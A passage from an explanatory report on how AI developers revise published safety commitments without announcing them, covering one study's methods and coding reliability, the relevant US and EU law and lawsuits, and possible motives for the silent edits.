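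A redline marks every changed word, so Zhu assigns redlined revisions a silent revision rate of zero. All five are Anthropic's, and their changes are not among the 392. Leaving out these revisions, which are the best documented, could make the overall rate look higher than it is, but probably not by much. Zhu traced one of the five in full, version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and found only five material changes. If the other four are of similar size, including all five would add about 25 announced changes and lower the strict rate from 64% to 60%.

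Zhu acknowledges that the zero is partly a result of the definition. Under the standard Zhu applies to an ordinary changelog, the two changes in version 3.1 whose direction Anthropic did not state would be partially announced at best, and the strict rate for that revision would be 40%. But a redline shows the old and new wording side by side, so readers can work out the direction of a change, which they can't do from a vague changelog entry. Zero therefore seems closer to the truth than 40%, at least for a redline short enough that people will read it.

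Readers can also miss a redline. *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found that Anthropic had dropped its ASL-4 promise and discussed the change in a linked redline, but had not flagged it in the main version history. A measure that gives every redline the top score rates this case the same as a prominent announcement.

Companies also choose when to publish a redline, and Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0. Redlines may therefore mostly accompany small revisions that are easy to document.

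### How the unit of counting affects the rate

The measured rate of unannounced change depends on how finely the researcher divides a text into commitments. Suppose a company rewrites a paragraph in which it promised to test its models, publish the results and share them with the government, and its changelog mentions only the testing. A researcher who treats the paragraph as one commitment will probably code the change as announced. One who splits it into three will find one announced change and two unannounced ones, a rate of 67%. Finer splitting tends to raise the rate because companies write changelogs by topic, whereas Zhu counts individual promises.

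Zhu tested this by grouping the September changes into the 99 sections of the old frameworks where they occurred. A section counted as announced if the company had fully announced at least one change in it. The strict rate fell from 67% to 49%, with an interval of 40% to 59%, and the lenient rate fell to 34%.

This rule is generous to the companies, since a section with one fully announced change doesn't count as silent, however many silent changes it also contains. Even so, about half of the sections that changed contained no fully announced change. Under a less generous rule, which counts a section as silent if more than half of its changes are silent, the strict rate was 66%. The proportion of silent changes is therefore large however one counts, but the exact figure of 64% depends on how the question is defined, and other researchers could reasonably define it differently.

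### Who did the coding

Deciding whether a company has announced a change takes judgement, so the results depend on who decides. A language model first coded all 710 rows and marked 120 of them as low-confidence. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, in which only one code needed changing.

Zhu designed the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and was the only person who settled doubtful cases. The review raised the strict rate by only about two percentage points, but this favoured the hypothesis, contrary to the September version's reassurance that the review "ran against the strict finding". The review moved 46 changes from silent to partially announced, which lowered the lenient rate but didn't affect the strict rate. It also moved eight from announced to partially announced, which raised the strict rate, and none in the other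 direction.

For the November version, Zhu added three independent runs of the first coding, a blind re-coding of the 249 disputed rows, and a second coding of a sample. These checks are valuable, but the other coders were language models made by one of the companies in the study, which is a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that it affected the codes. A more ordinary problem is that similar models can misread a passage in the same way, so their agreement shows that they apply the rules consistently but not that they apply them correctly.

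The coders agreed less on announcement status when they had a real choice to make. Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For announcement status, alpha is about 0.85 across all 710 rows, but 318 of those rows involve no real choice, either because the commitment did not materially change or because xAI had published no account. On the rows where coders had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent, alpha was between 0.60 and 0.71.

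Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.8. Part of Zhu's range, 0.60 to 0.71, falls below the lower limit. Since the three codes are about equally common, coders choosing at random would disagree on roughly two-thirds of the changes. Zhu's alphas therefore mean that the coders disagreed on about 19% to 27% of them.

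### Which findings survived the re-coding

Comparing the two versions of the study shows which results depend heavily on these judgements.

| Result | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes with an account | 383 | 392 |
| Announced | 126 | 140 |
| Partially announced | 54 | 134 |
| Silent | 203 | 118 |
| Strict rate | 67% | 64% |
| Lenient rate | 53% | 30% |
| Existing commitments: share of changes that weaken | 77% | 75% |
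| Weakenings silent, strict reading | 75% | 70% |
| Strengthenings silent, strict reading | 50% | 52% |
| Gap between prose and itemised accounts | 11 points | 8 points |

The strict rate and the share of weakenings hardly changed. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings narrowed from 25 points to 18 but kept the same direction. The lenient rate changed far more, because the number of partially announced changes more than doubled. The confidence interval for the overall lenient rate in September was 48% to 58%, and the November rate was well outside it. For OpenAI, the lenient rate fell from 46% to 24%. Such intervals cover chance variation in the sample and assume the codes are correct, so they could not show that so many codes were wrong or at least disputable.

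The pattern makes sense because coders can usually tell whether a company has spelled out a change, and the strict rate depends only on that decision. The lenient rate depends on whether a general phrase such as "more realistic unilateral commitments" covers a particular deleted promise, which is harder to decide. The strict rate of about two-thirds is therefore fairly reliable for these eight revisions. The lenient rate of 30% is much less certain, and another round of coding could move it again in either direction.

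### Replications and replies

Nobody appears to have replicated the study, and none of the twelve developers appears to have responded to it publicly. In September, a version was under review for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

Zhu has made the study fairly easy to check. The published data include the framework files with their hashes, the passages Zhu compared, every code from each stage and the scripts that calculate the results. Anyone can run the scripts with either the earlier or the final codes to see how the figures change, but this checks only the arithmetic. To test the judgements, people with no connection to the study or the companies would need to read the 392 changes and the accounts, and code them without seeing Zhu's answers. The companies could also help by pointing to announcements that Zhu missed, since a single overlooked blog post could show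 that several changes coded as silent were announced.

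## What does the law require when a published commitment changes?

No general rule of American law prohibits a company from changing a voluntary promise on its website or requires it to announce the change. But a company can be liable if the old promise, or its account of the change, misleads people. California and the European Union have begun to require large AI developers to explain revisions to their safety frameworks, though neither requires a list of every commitment that changed.

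### When a broken promise is deceptive

The main American law on misleading consumers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The test has three elements:

- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
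- A consumer acting reasonably would have understood it in the misleading way.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

Zhu uses "material" in a different sense, which concerns whether the commitment itself changed. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that explicit claims and claims about health or safety are material. That presumption helps the FTC with a promise that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. It may help less with a promise to test a model for biological weapons skills, since a court could doubt that many people chose a chatbot for that reason.

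Suppose a company publishes the sentence "We test every new model before release" and then releases an untested one. If the sentence is still on the website, it is false. If the company deleted it the day before the release, the FTC could still cite it, but the case would be harder to bring because nothing on the current page is false. The FTC would have to argue that customers reasonably expected the promise to last and that the company should have told them it had ended.

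Most states have similar consumer laws, and their attorneys general can usually seek civil penalties for a first deception, which the FTC generally can't do under Section 5. Some state laws also address omissions directly. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act prohibits concealing or omitting a material fact with the intent that others rely on the omission. An unannounced edit might fall under this, but the state would have to prove intent, and comparing two versions of a commitment can't show that.

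### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

In February 2024, FTC staff published a blog post titled "AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive". They were concerned that companies would loosen their privacy promises to get more training data. They wrote that a company might break the law if it began using customers' data more freely and told customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

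The precedent is a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised on its website not to share customers' personal information without their consent. According to the FTC, it then rented the information to marketers, rewrote the policy to allow this, and applied the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC also alleged that Gateway had broken a promise to notify customers of such changes. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, and agreed to ask for consent before applying material changes to data it had already collected. The staff also cited a 2023 case against the genetic testing company 1Health.io, which had allegedly expanded its right to share customers' data retroactively. It also settled, so neither case produced a court ruling on the theory.

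The theory applies only loosely to safety commitments. Gateway's customers had given the company something of value in return for its promise, and the company still held it when the promise changed. Chatbot users have not usually given the developer anything in return for a promise about catastrophic risk. The FTC could more easily adapt the allegation about notice. In 2024, Anthropic promised to record differences between versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in a changelog. That promise gave readers a reason to trust the changelog, so an omission could mislead them even if the company was free to make the change.

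### Contract, negligence and securities claims

A promise on a public web page is usually not a contract. In 2004, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed claims that Northwest Airlines had broken its online privacy policy by giving passenger data to NASA. The court reasoned that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the privacy policy.

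Terms of service are contracts, and many include a clause allowing the company to change them by posting a new version with a new date. American courts often refuse to enforce such a change against customers who had no notice of it. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone company's customers did not have to keep checking its website for new terms. In a similar case, a court interpreted the supermarket chain Safeway's online terms as promising the same prices as in its stores, and found that Safeway had charged online customers more. Safeway later rewrote the terms, but the court held that the new wording did not bind existing customers, who had received no notice, and Safeway had to pay about $42 million.

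OpenAI's 2024 terms of use promised users thirty days' notice of changes that would materially harm them, and let all other changes take effect as soon as they were posted. Notice clauses like this don't protect readers of a safety framework unless the company has made the framework part of its terms.

Someone who has suffered an injury can also sue for negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States because courts judge a company by what was reasonable, not merely by what was common in its industry. A company's own policy can be used as evidence too. Breaking the policy is not automatically negligent, but a jury may ask why the company dropped a precaution it once thought sensible.

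Investors can sue over safety statements under Rule 10b-5 of the federal securities laws. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something material, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* says the legal risk arises when unmet commitments go from optimistic projections to misrepresentations. Its example is *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, a case about how a data company described its AI technology. General assurances that a company takes safety seriously will often be too vague to support a claim.

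In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths, but not pure silence, under Rule 10b-5(b), the clause on misleading statements. An incomplete changelog for a safety framework may be a half-truth, so a company that publishes one could be more exposed to a lawsuit under this clause than a company that publishes no account of its revisions.

Companies also now have more documents to keep consistent. The law firm Cooley warned in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that if the frameworks and reports required by new state laws diverge from a company's investor presentations, website claims or marketing, the company may face claims under securities, fraud or consumer law as well as the AI laws. Changing a promise in one document but leaving the old version in another creates this kind of divergence.

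### Lawsuits over OpenAI's safety statements

State attorneys general have begun to use OpenAI's published statements in court. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

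The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) presents OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of a marketing campaign, and argues that ChatGPT is neither reliable nor trustworthy. It also contrasts OpenAI's 2015 announcement that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" with its creation of a capped-profit company in 2019 and its removal of the caps in 2025. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* highlights another contrast. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to controlling AI smarter than humans, but Florida alleges that the team doing this work received 1% to 2%. If that is true, OpenAI broke its pledge even if it never edited the page that contained it.

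Florida's lawyers did notice one edit. They still quote OpenAI's earlier description of ChatGPT's memory feature as making it "more helpful as you chat", and add in a footnote that OpenAI has since changed the wording. But they cite many of OpenAI's other statements from live web pages, with the date they last viewed them. Florida will need saved copies of those pages if OpenAI changes them before trial.

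On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and of creating a public nuisance (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). They also say the company misled users about whether its safety testing was adequate while weakening its safeguards (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*).

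Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Idaho's attorney general arguing that OpenAI led people to believe that ChatGPT "puts safety first", and that their trust brought the company more users, more personal information and more revenue. Arizona's attorney general made nearly the same argument, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Both states are trying to show that the statements mattered to consumers, which is the third element of deception. This is easier to argue about a slogan that many consumers saw than about a clause in a safety framework.

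Arizona also argues that OpenAI moved away from its original public-interest mission, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Texas, which sued later in October, contrasted OpenAI's nonprofit origins with its commercial expansion, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Both states use the change of mission as background to their claim that OpenAI's statements to the public about its product were deceptive.

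According to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, the states seek financial penalties and clear disclosure of risks, and Arkansas also wants the court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them. The states' claims are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the states filed.

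A private plaintiff in Hawaii had already tried to use changed commitments more directly. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he accused the company of abandoning its key safety commitments and cited the computing pledge and the deleted ban on military use. He asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI demonstrated the safety measures it had called for. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. A plaintiff like him also has to show a personal injury, which is difficult when the complaint is that a company has become less careful in general.

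### Successive model rules in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents, who had a personal injury to plead, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Their son had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In an amended complaint that October, they relied on successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

The parents allege that under OpenAI's 2022 rules, the model was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before releasing the model their son used, OpenAI published the Model Spec, a new document with instructions for the model to keep talking, let users feel heard and point them to help. In February 2025, according to the parents, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations. They argue that OpenAI deliberately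 weakened its protections to keep users engaged.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It has said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use, which forbid people under 18 to use the service without a parent's consent. Both sides therefore rely on published rules. The later rules were arguably better, since a flat refusal can leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to.

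OpenAI published the new versions of its rules, so the Raines' case doesn't depend on the company having kept quiet about the changes. The earlier rules matter because they suggest that OpenAI knew of a more cautious approach and could have used it. A jury would still have to decide whether the changes made the product unsafe and whether they contributed to the death.

### Edits made after a harm

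Companies often tighten their rules after someone is harmed. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the injured person can't use such an improvement to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to make its product safer for fear of seeming to admit fault. A court may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

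The rule covers only measures that "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur". Deleting a broken promise makes nothing safer, so the rule would not exclude evidence of the deletion. It would not exclude the old version either, because that text existed before the harm. Both Model Spec changes that the Raines cite came before their son's death, so the rule does not cover them. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced later in 2025 are the kind of measure it covers.

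State courts have their own versions of this rule. California's protects companies facing claims of negligence or other culpable conduct, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. The Raines made both kinds of claim.

Companies must also preserve relevant documents once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. They can keep editing their websites if they save the old versions. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have taken reasonable steps to keep. A court can impose penalties under the rule only if the lost information can't be restored or replaced, so a good archived capture may protect a company from penalties for losing the page itself.

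An archived copy of the page can't replace the drafts, comments and messages that explain why the company changed it. If those records are lost and the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell the jury to assume that the missing material was unfavourable to the company only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The duty to preserve evidence is the most likely source of the evidence of intent that outsiders lack, but it helps only people who are already in a lawsuit.

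### Legal duties when a safety framework changes

Three sets of rules specifically address changes to published commitments: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely.

| | California: SB 53 | European Union: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
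|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Published in July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if their group's revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year | Signatories whose models carry "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Large developers, on the same thresholds as California |
| Which revisions count | "Material" modifications | Any update | "Material" modifications |
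| What they must provide | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework, with a changelog of how and why it changed, a version number and a date | The modified framework and a justification |
| To whom | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after confirming the update | 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | For breaches of the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

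California's SB 53 gives a published framework much more legal weight than it had before. A large developer must follow its own framework and not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties. Gallagher considers a $1 million penalty too small to deter OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion.

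The exact wording of a framework therefore matters. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, its February 2026 model, "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against a model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods. Two outside critics disagreed. SB 53 does not prevent a company in such a dispute from weakening the clause for the future.

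The law doesn't define a "material modification". Zhu points out that the phrase refers to the framework as a whole, whereas the study tests each commitment separately. A developer could argue that dropping one promise out of fifty did not materially modify the framework, so it need not give the public a justification. The EU Code avoids this problem because signatories must supply a changelog for every update, however small.

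But the Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office their full framework and its changelog, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company can therefore document a change in full for the AI Office without telling the public about it.

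xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 raises an obvious question about compliance. The previous version, dated two days before SB 53 took effect, was already titled a frontier AI framework, the law's own term. The June revision replaced a numerical limit on dishonest answers and made 43 other material changes by Zhu's count. Zhu, who finished the rules for coding the changes in September, found no account of them, although the thirty days had ended in July. If xAI counts as a large developer, which seems very likely, and if the changes were material in the legal sense, it owed the public a justification. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and may have missed a statement. xAI could also have sent a changelog to the AI Office, since it signed the part of the EU Code that covers safety.

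The state laws may not last. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published on 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It left its Responsible Scaling Policy in place as a voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner", with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic may have no legal duty to justify changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its more detailed promises.

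In the compliance framework, Anthropic commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. A changelog goes a little beyond what California requires. The version of 24 July 2026 includes these entries, which Zhu reproduces in full:

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, March 2026 | Risk levels in all four categories of danger, plus early-stage levels for harmful manipulation | To "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments" |
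| 1.2, June 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research | To "better reflect the underlying threat model" and clarify how the threshold works in practice |
| 1.2, June 2026 | The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| 2, July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research, again | To match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy |

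Each entry identifies a subject and gives a reason, so together they probably satisfy both the California law and the EU Code. But Anthropic doesn't give the old threshold or the new one, and doesn't state whether a model would now reach the threshold earlier or later than before. Readers can't compare the two versions to find out, because the portal that hosts the document no longer has versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2.

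The July entry contains a useful clue, since Anthropic published a redline of version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where a reader could look up the corresponding change. The June and March changes would still be unexplained, and the reader would be relying on a voluntary document to understand the legal one.

Readers can learn why a company acted from a justification, but not from a list of changes. However, a company can give a true and sensible reason for a revision without revealing what the revision did. For example, Anthropic's threat models may well have improved, but an improved threat model could lead to either a higher or a lower threshold.

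### A duty to list each material change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment, and to state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. Microsoft's vague 2026 changelog entry about its "update cadence" might then read: "Discussion of improvements to this framework: previously every six months, now at least every twelve. Weaker. Reason: to match regulatory obligations."

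The most predictable objection, that listing material changes would cost companies too much, is not very persuasive. Software can produce a redline in seconds. Deciding which changes are material takes longer, and Zhu counted 86 of them in Anthropic's version 3.0. But 86 short entries would take far fewer words than the 14,000 Anthropic wrote about that revision. The drafters also know what they meant to change, so the work should be easier for them than for an outsider. Smaller companies would be exempt if legislators kept California's revenue threshold.

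A more serious problem is that companies could meet the duty with a redline that buries the important changes. Zhu acknowledges this risk but also writes that a redline "satisfies the duty mechanically", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to state each change's direction. Anthropic published a redline for version 3.1 but never gave the direction of two changes, which concern how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports and which internal models those reports must cover. A redline would help even less with a complete rewrite. A duty worth having would require companies to publish the list as well as the redline, and to keep the old version online.

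Companies and their critics will also disagree about which changes are material and whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Zhu's data suggest that the first disagreement is manageable. Separate runs of a language model applying the study's definition almost always agreed on which changes were material (alpha of at least 0.92), though nobody has yet tested whether people unconnected with the study would agree as often. The second is harder to resolve, because a company can sincerely regard a simpler rule as a stronger one. Printing the old and new wording side by side would let readers judge for themselves. In California, a company that knowingly described a weakening as an improvement might also violate SB 53, which already prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

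The most serious objection is that companies would promise less. If every weakened commitment is publicly listed, a cautious lawyer will advise against making detailed commitments at all. Anthropic's decision to put its legal obligations in a less detailed document suggests that companies respond this way. Microsoft's edit may be another example. SB 53 and the EU Code both require a framework review at least every twelve months, and Microsoft may have replaced a stricter voluntary rule with that legal minimum.

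However, these companies were responding to liability for breaking a promise. A duty to list changes would add little to that liability, because anyone preparing a lawsuit can already compare the versions. It would mostly help readers who lack the time to compare them. A legislature worried about frameworks that commit companies to little could also set minimum requirements for their content, which Gallagher favours. Gallagher argues that independent audits will achieve little if companies write easy standards for themselves, and that a separate body should write the standards, as in financial accounting.

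Others doubt that anyone can write good standards yet. Dean Ball, whose argument Gallagher summarises, considers it a strength of SB 53 that it leaves the substance to developers, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to settle on the best rules. A duty to list changes is compatible with his position, because developers would still be free to choose and abandon their commitments as long as they said which ones they had abandoned.

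The AI Office could start checking for unannounced changes without a new law. It is entitled to each signatory's framework within five business days of an update, so it can compare the versions itself and ask a company about any change missing from the changelog. Publishing the results would be harder because some of the text it holds is confidential.

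## Why do companies change commitments without saying so?

A company that changes a commitment without saying so decides both what the commitment should say and what to tell the public, though it may not make the second decision consciously. The reason for the change often doesn't explain why the company didn't announce it. For example, competition may have led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, but Anthropic announced that change, and a rival's progress doesn't explain why a company would leave a clause out of a changelog.

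### New customers

If companies edit commitments to win customers, we would expect them to drop the clauses that block a particular sale at about the time they pursue it. OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military use fits this explanation, since the company itself mentioned a project with the Pentagon's research agency.

Anthropic's 2026 revision is probably not a second case, despite the timing. On 24 February, the day the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to roll back the company's safeguards by that Friday or risk losing a $200 million contract. Duffy and Eadicicco reported both events in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* and wrote that it was not clear whether they were connected.

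Most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was unconnected to its revision of the promise to pause. The dispute was about customers' possible use of Claude for AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the promise limited what Anthropic itself could build. Anthropic also refused to give way on either use, which would be unlikely if it were rewriting its policies to please the Pentagon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business when it filed to sell shares to the public. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the revision, has said that he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum.

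### Competition

A company under competitive pressure is likely to drop promises that slow it down and that its rivals have not made. It is also likely to add terms that make its commitments depend on what rivals do, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025.

Companies rarely explain these decisions themselves, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did so in an interview with Time. He said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Duffy and Eadicicco understood him to mean that safety motivated Anthropic more than competition did. But his safety argument also depends on competition, because it assumes that less careful developers would take the lead if Anthropic stopped. A company that only wanted to protect its sales could make the same argument, so the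 interview can't show which motive mattered more.

Others in the industry have reasoned the same way. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi saw a similar position in the company's October 2026 share filing. On that reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

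A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). Kaplan was talking about training, and a company can train a model without releasing it, so the pause doesn't contradict him. But it suggests that competition leaves more room for restraint than his remarks implied.

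The pause also shows what Anthropic gained by dropping its commitment. It can still hold a model back, but it now largely decides for itself when to do so and when to resume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Under Version 3.0, whether Anthropic holds a model back depends mostly on its willingness to do so.

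### A new government

The evidence that changes of government drive the edits is mixed. If they do, several companies should revise their promises soon after an election, starting with the promises the new administration dislikes. Google dropped its pledge on weapons two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, and Anthropic's list of Biden-era commitments disappeared from its website within another month or so. But Anthropic restored the list while Trump was still president, and OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use a year before he took office.

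Duffy and Eadicicco reported that Anthropic itself described the policy that version 3.0 replaced as out of step with the anti-regulatory mood in Washington. Karnofsky has explained why that mood mattered. In 2023, he helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, when the prospects for strict regulation seemed near their peak. He hoped that governments would treat the voluntary policies as a minimum and write them into law. When they didn't, a company that kept the strictest promises was bound by them without knowing whether its rivals would ever face the same rules.

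However, Karnofsky said he had understood this for some time and that it did not prompt the revision. Politics seems to have removed a reason to keep the promise, and other problems led Anthropic to rewrite it.

### Promises that proved unworkable

Karnofsky described those problems in detail on the day Anthropic published version 3.0. In his view, a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and only some of the old policy's targets were achievable.

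One target that worked was to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic had to build new filters into its production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something like the policy, because the departments involved had other priorities.

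Staff generally understood the targets for more capable models to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from thieves backed by a foreign state. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such security by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of protection to be impossible at present.

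He also thought the policy put pressure on the company's judgement. If a company must stop work when it finds a model dangerous, its staff have a strong incentive to find the model safe. The evidence was also less clear than companies had expected when they wrote their early policies. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its new model was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

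Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account is specific, and parts of it are awkward for the company. He wrote that the unilateral commitments had never been a good idea, and that he wished the first version had not so strongly implied that the company was making them.

One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold them to it. He argued that if the promise had depended on what other developers did, the policy could have said so. Karnofsky pointed out that METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for that situation. Both may be right, because employees could have described the policy more firmly than the people who devised the idea did. A company also may not have a single reason for what it does. Karnofsky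 acknowledged that his account of what had changed differed from that of Anthropic's leadership, and said he believed both accounts were honest.

A company that finds a promise unworkable has a respectable reason to change it, so it is probably willing to say what went wrong. Unworkable promises therefore explain announced changes, such as the end of the pause commitment, better than silent ones.

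### Avoiding bad press or an admission

Companies generally disclose the changes that journalists care about most, which suggests that avoiding bad press, the most obvious reason for silence, is not the main one. Anthropic announced the end of its promise to pause, and Meta recorded the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu likewise found companies more open about which dangers they test for than about governance.

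Companies may announce the changes that reporters would find anyway and keep quiet about the rest. This subtler version of the explanation fits better, but a company that listed its most important changes and didn't bother with the others would leave the same record.

A company may also want to avoid admitting that it has already broken a promise. Announcing the promise's removal invites people to ask whether the company ever kept it. Two of OpenAI's unlisted changes fit this explanation, since a critic claims that the company was already ignoring its promises of independent audits and tests of fine-tuned models. Anthropic, by contrast, openly narrowed its security standard eight days before the deadline for meeting it, although critics were bound to suspect that it couldn't comply.

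Nobody has tested this explanation properly. A researcher would need to know which deleted commitments the company had been keeping, and outsiders can rarely find out.

### Housekeeping, and whose job it is

A company may not announce an edit because the person making it sees it as tidying up. If so, such edits are likely to be small and to strengthen commitments about as often as they weaken them. The company is also likely to seem surprised when anyone objects, as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark did when he said that the missing White House commitments were not "a change in substance".

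It is hard to tell from outside whether an edit is routine, as one by xAI shows. Within two days of publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI replaced the file with a new version. The only change was the removal of "AISI", probably Britain's AI Security Institute, from the organisations with which xAI said it had identified topics for its biological weapons filter. xAI may simply have been correcting a mistake, but the edit also removed the suggestion that a government body had helped to design the filter.

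Housekeeping is a poor explanation for OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military use, since the company later gave a policy reason for it.

Companies may also fail to announce changes because nobody is responsible for listing them. If so, a company should list its changes inconsistently until it gives someone the task. xAI, which has never published such a list, may be an example. But Anthropic published redlines for smaller revisions and not for version 3.0. It evidently had people who could produce one, so not having assigned the task is at best part of the explanation.

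### Authors who don't see what they have dropped

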